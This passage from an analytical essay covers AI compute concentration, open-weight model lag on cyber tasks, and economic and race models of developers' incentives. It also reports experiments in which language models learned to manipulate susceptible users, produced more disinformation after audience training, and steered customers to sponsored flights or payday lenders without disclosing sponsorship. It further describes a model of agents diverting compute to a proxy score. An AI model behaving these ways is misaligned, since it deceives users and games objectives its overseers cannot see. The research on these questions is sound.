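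The advantage is probably more durable in recommendation, because predicting what someone will click next requires records of what people clicked before, and public text cannot replace them. Meta attributes growth in use and revenue in 2025 to trillions of AI-powered recommendations a day. The most concentrated data is therefore also the data most closely tied to the owner's commercial interest in attention.

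**Training environments** are simulated tasks in which a model can practise and receive an automatic score, such as a faulty program with tests that check whether the model has repaired it. Reinforcement learning depends on them. Developers build or buy many of them privately, so there is little basis for estimating anyone's share.

*Kimi K3*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI's description of its own model of that name, reports that the model scored 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work on a computer's command line. It lists two leading American models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at 88.0% and 88.8%. The comparison uses different supporting software for different models. Still, the scores suggest that Moonshot AI found enough practice material to match its American rivals on this kind of task, whatever environments they hold.

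A company without its own collection of examples can also obtain some training data from a published model. Fortune (2026) reports that the American start-up Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, to generate some of the data for refining its Inkling model. Data kept inside a government or a hospital does not spread in this way, and whoever controls it can still obtain the "asset gain" that Goemans and colleagues describe.

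### How far open-weight models lag

The most direct test of whether concentrated inputs produce a monopoly is how long others take to publish a comparable model. Epoch AI measures this with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. Eight points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026).

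In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the lag at three months and 7 points. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the change since then as a slight widening. The change is small compared with the uncertainty in individual scores, so it does not establish a trend, but it also gives no sign that the gap is closing.

Epoch's table also contains estimates of training compute for some models:

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (operations) | Index score |
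|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 came within 2 points of GPT-5's score less than six months later, apparently with about one-eleventh of the compute. It scored 22 points higher than GPT-4 with less than a third of GPT-4's compute. This is the access effect that Pilz and colleagues describe. Grok 4 shows that a very large training run does not guarantee a lead, although Epoch labels the compute figure for Grok 4 speculative.

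This comparison is somewhat too favourable to the followers, because training compute covers only the run that produced the model and not the failed experiments behind it. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on research and experiments rather than final training runs. Later developers can avoid some of that spending by copying methods that work or by training on a stronger model's output. Followers therefore spend less partly because the leader has already paid for the experiments, and their low spending does not show that they could have reached the frontier first.

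#### Cyber capabilities

The lag on dangerous tasks is worth measuring separately because it may be longer or shorter than the average lag. AISI compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models on two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by five months.

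The longer test was a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a Claude model that came out seven months earlier and was not at the cyber frontier at the time. AISI gives less weight to this result because it has only a few such simulations. The simulations also lack the active defenders of a well-protected network.

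AISI puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. AISI probably understates what the open models can do, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. But it warns that the result does not predict how soon open models will match the large jump in cyber ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

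Other evaluators find a similar or larger gap. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model when it was released, but was significantly less capable than the best closed American models. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the later GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. It is therefore uncertain whether the gap has continued to narrow since AISI's evaluation.

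A model that trails by half a year can still do harm. Epoch also found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

All these figures count from public release. A developer may use a stronger model internally for months before selling access to it, in which case the lag behind the leading companies' best models is longer than any of these estimates.

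### Kimi K3 and the cost of open weights

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in July 2026 and then published its 2.8 trillion parameters. The company says it is the first open model of roughly 3 trillion parameters. Kimi K3 is a "mixture of experts", which means that much of its network is divided into specialised parts, or experts. It uses only 16 of its 896 experts for each token, so about 104 billion parameters are active at a time.

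Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that Kimi K3 came fourth on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, a little behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot's own figures put K3 nearly level with these two American models on several tests of coding and office work, but further behind Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. K3 scored 43.5% on that exam without tools, compared with 53.3% for Fable 5.

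Kimi K3 is strong evidence against a monopoly on capability, but weaker evidence that capable models can be built without concentrated wealth. Its developer, Moonshot, raised $2 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of more than $20 billion, according to Fortune. Apart from publicly funded projects, the leading open models come from companies that can pay for large training runs and have chosen to give the resulting models away, which they could stop doing.

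Running the model is expensive too. Its mixture-of-experts design reduces computation, but the hardware must still keep all 2.8 trillion parameters in memory. Moonshot stores most of them in 4 bits each, for a total of about 1.4 terabytes, which is far more memory than a personal computer has. Tom's Hardware cites a similar Bloomberg estimate of nearly 1.5 terabytes. The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* relays a Reuters report that most users are unlikely to host the model themselves because of the cost.

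But they can rent it. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens, while Anthropic charges $50 for the same amount from Fable 5. Since the parameters are public, other companies with enough hardware can also run the model, subject to Moonshot's licence. The hyperscalers' cloud services already offer open-weight models from several developers. The hyperscalers would earn money from the chips either way, but a customer who disliked one provider's restrictions could move to another.

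Businesses also build on open models. The programming company Cursor used a Kimi model to develop its Composer 2 coding agent, and the delivery company DoorDash uses Kimi K2.6 for simpler work. Whoever modifies a copy becomes its owner and can remove the original developer's commercial preferences. AISI warns that they can also remove the model's safeguards.

More people can run smaller models. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier AI within a year of the frontier reaching it.

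### Training across scattered machines

People would depend less on wealthy publishers if they could pool their own machines to train a large model. This is difficult because every machine must repeatedly share its adjustments to the model with the others during training, and internet connections are far slower than the links inside a data centre. Newer methods let each site train for many steps before exchanging a compressed summary of the changes.

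Published runs of this kind have grown quickly from a small base. In late 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens using machines on three continents. Covenant-72B followed in March 2026, with 72 billion parameters trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens using hardware that volunteers connected over the internet. Its developers described it as the largest run of its type to date, though others may have surpassed it since.

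A standard rule of thumb is that training compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. This gives about 6 × 10²² operations for INTELLECT-1 and about 5 × 10²³ for Covenant-72B. The Covenant-72B figure is about a twelfth of Epoch's estimate for Kimi K2.5, less than a hundredth of its estimate for GPT-5, and around a thousandth of its estimate for Grok 4.

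That gap is large, but an eightfold increase in under a year and a half is fast. Besides coping with slow connections, volunteers would need to outpace the growth in frontier developers' compute, which is about fourfold a year, while also supplying compute for experiments, reinforcement learning and inference. Large companies can use the same methods to link their own data centres, and they would still control all the machines.

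### Centralised compute and lasting monopoly

The measurements support most of the first proposition. Five companies own over two-thirds of the world's AI compute, and the most capable models come from developers that each use the equivalent of hundreds of thousands or millions of H100s. The proposition is less accurate about data. Public text is widely available and licensed text is for sale, but interaction records are concentrated among popular services. There is too little evidence on training environments for a firm judgement.

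Chinese developers released open models that trailed the frontier by only months, although they had much less compute than their American rivals. All Chinese companies together owned about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, less than OpenAI alone was using. Smuggled and rented chips may have added a good deal to that, but not enough to close the gap. Concentrated ownership of compute therefore does not mean that one owner, or a handful, will keep advanced capability to themselves.

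But a four-month lag can last indefinitely. If open models always match the closed models of four months earlier, closed developers always stay ahead, and the same delay means a larger gap in ability when progress speeds up. The convergence theorems allow this combination of a permanent lead and steady diffusion on a "mighty" metric. The leading owners get first use of each new capability, and their restraint, or lack of it, can matter for a few months before someone else publishes an equivalent.

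The measured lag of months depends on a small number of publishers. Epoch's and AISI's estimates cover a period in which Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and a few others could afford to train near-frontier models and were willing to release them. If competitive training runs became too expensive for these companies, or if they decided to sell access instead, the lag could lengthen abruptly without any change in the scaling laws.

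## Economic and political models of owners' incentives

Leading developers have each new capability to themselves for at least a few months, and during that time they decide what to do with it. Economic models can show when a self-interested owner will make the choice the public would want, and what has to change when it will not.

### Gains, harms and the owner's share

In this hypothetical example, an owner is considering an act, such as releasing a model early or tuning a feed to hold attention longer. The act earns the owner G and does total harm H. The owner bears a share s of that harm, perhaps through lost customers or fines, and other people bear the rest.

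In purely monetary terms, society is better off without the act when H exceeds G. The owner is better off without it only when sH exceeds G, that is, when H exceeds G/s. When H is between G and G/s, the owner therefore gains from an act that leaves society worse off. With G = 10 and s = 2%, private and public interests conflict for every H between 10 and 500.

The effect of greater capability depends on which of these quantities it changes:

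| Case | G | H | s | Harm to owner (sH) | Owner's choice | Better for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 5 | 2% | 0.1 | Act | Act |
| Capability raises harm | 10 | 50 | 2% | 1 | Act | Refrain |
| Capability raises harm much further | 10 | 600 | 2% | 12 | Refrain | Refrain |
| Capability raises gain and harm | 100 | 500 | 2% | 10 | Act | Refrain |
| Liability raises the owner's share | 10 | 50 | 25% | 12.5 | Refrain | Refrain |

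The owner and society disagree about an act whenever the ratio of harm to gain, H/G, lies between 1 and 1/s, which is 50 here because the owner bears 2% of the harm. If greater capability raises only the harm, the conflict appears when the harm exceeds the gain and disappears when the owner's 2% share of the harm exceeds it too. If capability also raises the gain, the conflict can continue at any scale. For example, the ratio is 5 for an act that earns 10 and does harm of 50, and also for one that earns 100 and does harm of 500. The owner goes ahead with both, but society's net loss rises from 40 to 400.

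Liability increases s, the share of the harm that the owner bears. Raising s from 2% to 25% lowers the top of the conflict range from 500 to 40, and the range would disappear if the owner bore all the harm.

Self-restraint can have the same effect without a law. Suppose the owner gives harm to others a fraction w of the weight it gives harm to itself. It then refrains when (s + w(1 − s))H exceeds G, where H is the total harm, s is the share that falls on the owner, and G is the owner's gain. With G = 10, H = 50 and s = 2%, it refrains if w is above about 18%. If the harm is only 12, w has to be above 83%. An owner with modest concern for other people would therefore avoid harms much larger than its own gain, but it would have to be almost impartial to avoid harms only slightly larger. The calculation assumes that the owner knows H. An owner who sincerely estimates a harm of 50 at 5 will go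 ahead however much it cares about others.

### Objectives that leave people out

A company that optimises a measurable target makes millions of small choices, and nobody weighs the harm of each one. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens to the things such a target omits.

In this model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a machine an objective that includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but all of them draw on limited resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. The machine keeps raising its score on the objective for as long as it can.

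Their first theorem shows that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that counts towards its score, so the process would not yet have settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with content recommendation. A designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total value is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the model caps the sum of the squares of the four amounts at 100. The machine's objective includes only revenue and engagement because they are easier to measure.

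Suppose, for illustration, that revenue and engagement both start at 1 and diversity and well-being both start at 7, for a total value of 16. As the machine shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, all four reach 5 and total value rises to 20. But the machine continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and diversity and well-being are at zero, which brings total value down to about 14. The machine's score rises throughout, so a designer who watched only the score would see no reason to stop it.

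The loss in this example is limited because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. The second theorem gives the conditions for worse outcomes:

- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This is typical when each extra unit of a good adds less value or costs more resources.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

Under these conditions, optimising any fixed objective that omits an attribute the person values eventually pushes their welfare below any given level, provided that attribute can fall low enough.

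In this model, the person who leaves something out of the objective is the one harmed, so the theorem describes a failure of direct alignment. But the mathematics also applies when the omitted interests are other people's. If the full list of attributes is everything society values, and the objective contains only what the owner values, strong optimisation harms everyone else's interests wherever they compete with the owner's for resources, and the owner may be content with the result.

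The theorem assumes that goods left out of the objective do not raise the machine's score, so it does not apply to people whose work or purchases the owner needs. For example, a company that needs healthy employees has a reason to protect their health even if its only objective is profit.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two remedies can work. The machine can leave the omitted attributes as they are, or the person can revise the objective at regular intervals. Revision works if the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. At each revision, the person selects the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use.

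Regularly revising the objective would help Mark if the polarisation dismayed him. If he were indifferent, someone else, such as a regulator, would need the power to revise the objective or to forbid changes to what it leaves out.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) identifies conditions under which an AI system judged only by outcomes is safe if it is incompetent but may cause a catastrophe if it is highly capable. For example, a robot that runs an untrained neural network will probably fall over and do no harm. A highly capable agent with a slightly wrong goal may rearrange the world to suit that goal. To prevent this without limiting the agent's capability, the designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about human preferences. Under the same conditions, limiting capability by the right amount both averts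 catastrophe and produces valuable results.

This result goes further than the proposition that social alignment does not grow with compute, since beyond some level more capability makes matters worse. The danger arises even if the designer wants the best for everyone, so good motives are not enough to prevent it. The model assumes an idealised agent that knows its environment and finds the best possible strategy for a fixed goal. The result is therefore a warning about very capable future systems and weaker evidence about current ones, which optimise imperfectly and whose developers retrain them often.

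### Reputation, customers and liability

Korinek and Balwit list markets as one remedy for failures of social alignment. The argument for markets is that they can make the owner bear more of the harm, so that restraint is in the owner's own interest.

Reputation can deter an owner from a harmful act if customers would leave after learning of it. Suppose the act earns 10 and the customers it would drive away bring in 3 a year in profit. At an interest rate of 10%, those future profits are worth 30 today. If the chance of discovery is one half, the act has an expected cost of 15, which exceeds the 10 it earns, so even an owner with no concern for the public will refrain.

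Customers can credibly threaten to leave when a comparable product is available, and open-weight models help provide one. Investors and skilled employees can apply similar pressure because a company needs both.

Reputation restrains a company only if people find out about the harm, trace it to the company, and have something to withhold in response. Mark's users may enjoy the feed that polarises their country, and people who never use it cannot punish him by leaving. Some customers, such as advertisers buying attention, even pay for the harmful feature. Customer choice therefore protects customers much better than it protects everyone else.

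Liability can protect people who are not a company's customers, because anyone the company injures can sue it. Its main weakness is that a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose that releasing a model earns 10 and carries a 1% chance of causing 100,000 in harm. The expected harm is 1,000. But a company worth 500 can lose at most 500, so its expected cost is only 5, even if the law makes it liable for all the harm. Since that is less than the 10 it earns, it will release the model. Requiring the company to hold enough insurance would change this calculation, as would penalising carelessness before an accident happens.

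#### What prices can do

Prices may also impose discipline. In Pinter's model, they restrain AI agents that divert computing capacity from the companies that own the agents. The model does not cover owners who harm the public.

Each company in the model gives its computing capacity to an AI agent. The agent values the company's profit, but it also values a "proxy score" that the owner does not care about, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. The agent divides the capacity between useful work and raising this score. The owner knows what the agent values but cannot control how it uses the capacity.

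If agents throughout the economy divert more computing capacity from useful work, companies have less useful computing for their employees to work with, so they want to hire fewer people and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful computing more profitable, so an agent that values profit has a stronger reason to put capacity back into useful work.

The risk of a loss common to all companies weakens this effect. Pinter assumes that diversion makes such a loss more likely and that the loss destroys income but does not affect the proxy score. For example, a 10% chance of losing half of all income reduces the expected return on useful work by 5%, while the reward for diversion stays the same. Agents then divert more, which raises the risk again. The economy can end up with a little diversion or a lot, depending on what the agents expect.

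Pinter asked frontier language models for plausible parameter values, and their central answers implied little diversion. These answers are AI-generated estimates and do not measure how much diversion occurs.

One part of the analysis does apply to owners. When companies decide how much computing capacity to install, each treats the common risk as fixed, although together they determine it. In the single-industry version of the model, they install too much because each bears only a fraction of the risk that its own investment adds, as when s is small in the earlier example. Companies do not always install too much, however. In an example with two industries, they install too little in one of them.

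### Races between owners

Competition can also weaken restraint by raising the gain from acting first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this effect.

In one model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each chooses a level of precaution p between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). A team's score is its capability minus its precaution, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability p and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is high, capability affects who wins more than precaution does.

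A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". The team is indifferent to who wins at e = 0 and regards a rival's success as equally bad as a disaster at e = 1.

The simplest case is the one where nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. If a team reduces its precaution by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth pe to the team. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which the team wins, where n is the number of teams. Gain and cost balance at:

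p = μ/(en)

If this comes to more than 1, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), which increases with both enmity and the number of teams. The formulas in the paper give the following probabilities when μ = 1:

| Enmity | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
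| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Halving enmity reduces the risk in every row, and knowing about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. Additional teams usually add risk, except when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. In that case, weak teams are the ones that cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With μ = 5 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

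When all capabilities are public, the leader's precaution equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so a larger lead allows more precaution. In this model, concentrated compute could therefore make a disaster less likely by giving one developer a large lead. But the model leaves out everyone outside the race, so a winner that avoids disaster and then uses its AI purely for its own benefit counts as a complete success.

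#### Speed, safety and shared hazard

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents one of the more recent models, in which firms compete to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. Each firm chooses how to divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and raises the risk of catastrophe.

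They also find that above a critical number of firms, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why some executives warn of disaster while investing billions in the technology, although sincere confidence in their own company's safety work would also explain it.

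Whether extra resources raise or lower the risk depends on the same critical number of competitors. Below that number, extra resources can lower the risk because firms spend some of them on safety, but above it they raise the risk. More compute can therefore help avoid catastrophe, but only when firms have a market incentive to spend it on safety.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* distinguishes two reasons for laboratories to rush. Speeding up improves a laboratory's chance of commercial leadership, and the laboratory bears only part of the danger it adds. In an illustrative scenario with three laboratories, each takes into account only a third of the hazard it adds. If they race, they pass through the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, the stage would last 69 months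 and the risk would be about 4%.

By the paper's averaged estimate, the contest for leadership accounts for about 65% of this difference in risk, and the shared hazard accounts for the rest. If racing carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 44%. The 75% figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the results show how the two reasons compare under stated assumptions and do not predict a catastrophe. The common rule also leaves out consumers and others with no stake in the laboratories, and a rule for the whole public might require even more caution.

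In one model, a single laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a rule that applies to all laboratories, because its rivals slow down only partly. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful. In their model, a firm that convincingly commits to moving cautiously can lead its competitors to slow down too, and all of them may benefit.

Openness could also remove the reason to race. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in the model they would all slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, publication is delayed and incomplete, and it also reaches people outside any agreement.

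#### When self-interest favours a slower pace

The strongest reply to the race models, Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), also assumes that firms care only about profit. It models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and if the more capable firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

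When this risk is low, both firms racing is the only stable outcome of the kind they mainly study. When it is high, racing is not stable, and firms can keep pace with safety research without a government telling them to. In between, either outcome can persist, so two firms may race simply because each expects the other to.

Suppose that two firms are level with each other and with safety research, that racing side by side would raise each firm's profits by 10% a year, and that safety research advances at half the firms' top speed. If the firms pace themselves, advancing only as fast as safety research, they give up half of that growth, or 5% a year. They therefore do better by pacing if racing carries a risk equivalent to a constant chance of disaster above 5% a year.

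Pacing is harder to sustain when firms hide their capabilities. A firm that develops a model in secret can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes cheating more attractive. Armstrong and colleagues found that information about capabilities increases danger, but in their model each team sets its precautions only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms use what they learn to respond to a rival that cheats.

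This restraint requires no sacrifice, since each firm slows down to protect its own profits. That counts against the proposition that the public depends on owners' willingness to give something up. But the mechanism applies only to disasters that would also ruin the owners, so it gives Mark no reason to change a profitable recommender that harms only other people.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, add another reason for delay. Companies may wait to learn from rivals' experiments, and too few may enter the market as a result. They also find that the advantage of moving first can cause premature releases, and that this is more likely when companies' technologies are similar.

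The available behavioural evidence suggests that a competitor's position in a race affects how safely it develops AI. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race and chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players also responded to their opponent's previous move. This fits the race models, though executives face boards, regulators and far larger stakes than the players did.

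### Labour and consent

Much of the constraint on owners comes from people who have something owners need. Two works from 2025 argue that advanced AI could remove this leverage.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that people could lose control over the systems that govern their lives without a sudden AI takeover. Economies and states have served people partly because they needed people to function. Companies needed workers and customers, and governments needed taxpayers, officials to carry out orders, and soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI can do this work more cheaply, each organisation has a reason to rely less on people, and those that do not may lose out to those that do.

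The process could follow from current trends and incentives, without a breakthrough in capability or hostile AI, and even if every system obeyed its owner. A company that wanted to keep its human staff might lose business to one that did not. The paper argues that individual self-restraint is too weak a safeguard and calls for international coordination, regulation and ways to strengthen human influence.

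*The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, puts more weight on the incentives of those in power. The title refers to the "resource curse", the theory that governments with large oil revenues neglect their citizens because they do not depend on their taxes. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a similar effect on companies and states. A government that taxes workers gains from schools, hospitals and sound courts, because these make its people more productive. If most of its revenue came from data centres, it would have much less reason to provide them.

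In the externality example, a government that depends on its citizens' work bears a large share of the harm from neglecting them. As AI replaces their work, that share falls and the range of conflict grows, even if the government's character does not change. The same reasoning applies to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. An owner whose objective omits the public still has to look after people who contribute to production, but only while they contribute.

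#### Replies to the political argument

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment, including this one, for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. The objection has some merit, because disempowerment would itself cause disruption. Mass unemployment could reduce the demand that pays for new data centres, or lead voters to demand limits on AI while they still had the power to impose them. Anyone who extrapolates from present incentives needs to explain why such reactions would come too late.

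The objection casts more doubt on how far the process would go than on whether the mechanism exists. *Gradual Disempowerment* does not assume any single leap in capability, and existing AI could keep spreading through companies and government offices during a pause in progress. A pause would give people time to respond but would not restore the bargaining power of workers whom companies had already replaced.

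The most serious difficulty for *The Intelligence Curse* is the evidence behind its analogy with the resource curse. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over long periods and found that reliance on oil and minerals did not promote dictatorship. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross's *The Big Oil Change* (2014) re-examined that analysis and concluded that oil did hinder transitions to democracy after the upheavals of the 1970s. The effect of resource wealth seems to depend on the period and on a country's institutions, so governments do not always abandon citizens whose taxes they do not need.

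Established democracies also have protections that many oil states lacked when they became rich. Citizens can vote whether or not they have jobs, and legislators can tax the owners of data centres or reserve certain decisions for people. Some work may stay with people because customers prefer a human nurse or priest. These protections weaken the argument most in countries where courts and elections already constrain the powerful. They are less reassuring if AI also replaces the officials and soldiers whose cooperation a government would need to ignore an election.

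Oil is an imperfect guide to the effects of AI. It brings in revenue but doesn't replace workers, so an oil state still needs teachers, police officers and engineers. A technology that replaced most kinds of labour would remove more of the public's leverage than oil did, and no country has yet experienced such a technology.

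## Experiments on models serving conflicting interests

An owner's incentives affect the public partly through what its models learn in training and what operators tell them to do. Researchers can imitate both on a small scale by training a model to benefit one party, or instructing it to favour that party, and measuring what other people lose. They can also compare models of different sizes to see whether larger ones better protect people whose interests conflict with the operator's.

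### Training for an audience's approval

An early experiment of this type was Williams, Carroll and colleagues' *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), which trained language models to win positive feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate susceptible users. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behaved normally with everyone else, so averaging over all users would have hidden most of the harm. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively.

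Later experiments had models try to beat a competitor rather than please one user. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used two open-weight models of about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social-media posts about real news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o mini chose between them.

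El and Zou then trained the models in two ways. One method taught the model to reproduce the version that most of the audience preferred. The other, which they call text feedback, also taught it to predict the audience's reasons. Afterwards, GPT-4o checked messages about new items for false or harmful content. These are the results for text feedback:

| Behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
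|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Disinformation in social-media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Training also made the messages more successful. The trained Qwen's posts won 57.5% of contests against the untrained version's, and the trained Llama's sales pitches won about 56% against its untrained version's. El and Zou checked only one case with real people, who showed a similar preference, choosing the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

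Harmful content became more common in nine of the ten pairs of figures, although the prompts told the models to stay truthful. This roughly fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted goods, because the models were rewarded for appealing to the audience but not for accuracy. However, popularity and accuracy do not always conflict, since Llama's social-media posts became both more popular and more accurate.

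The study's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two differently trained versions of Llama. The version with the 6.3% gain had a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation. The reported 188.6% rise in disinformation is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts, which is large but starts from a low level.

When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and education instead of by biography, populism and misrepresentation still increased. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

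The main weakness is that trained models are compared only with untrained ones. After training, Qwen's sales pitches misrepresented products more often but were hardly more successful, so some of the change may come from fine-tuning itself rather than competition. A stronger test would add a model trained on randomly chosen messages. Real audiences might also notice and punish fabrications, which the simulated people had little means of doing.

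### Instructions to favour a sponsor

An owner can also change a model's behaviour without training, through the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that users normally do not see. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models from seven families as assistants on a flight-booking site. The system prompt encouraged the models to favour certain airlines but did not order them to. When a customer asked for a recommendation, the model had to choose between a sponsored flight and a comparable one at roughly half the price.

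Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. Wu and colleagues ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer, and chose the sponsoring airlines at random so that a model's existing bias for or against an airline could not explain the result. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

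To find out what drove these choices, they varied the commission and the customer's wealth and fitted this equation:

Log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β·(cₙ − cₛ)/w + γ·r·cₛ

cₙ and cₛ are the prices of the ordinary and the sponsored flight, w is the customer's wealth and r is the commission rate. The constant α is the model's general tendency to recommend the sponsor. β measures how strongly the model responds to the extra cost relative to the customer's wealth, and γ how strongly it responds to the commission. Most models responded to the customer's wealth, but their response to the commission was less consistent. They seem to have followed a hint about what the company wanted without trying to maximise its revenue. Another possible reason is that many models already recommended the sponsor so often that a higher commission could do little to increase the rate.

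In a second task, the customer had already picked an airline that was not a sponsor, but every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. No model lied about the flights, but when models mentioned a sponsored alternative, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.5, which was among the least likely to push the expensive flight, almost never disclosed the sponsorship.

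In a third task, a prompt asked models to promote payday lenders, which make short-term, very expensive loans, and the customer was in financial trouble. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended the lenders in at most 1% of trials, while every other model did so in over 60%. The prompt asked models to promote the lenders only when necessary for the user's benefit, so a model that recommended them was arguably also disobeying its operator.

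That makes it harder to interpret these results as obedience to a selfish owner, and so does a further test in which the prompt told the models to act only in the customer's interest. Most then recommended the sponsor less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini generally recommended it more often, frequently in over 90% of trials. Those two models would have served a booking site badly if it wanted to put customers first.

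In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments on ten newer open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials. When the customer first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1.0%. For the OpenAI models, it fell from 53% to zero.

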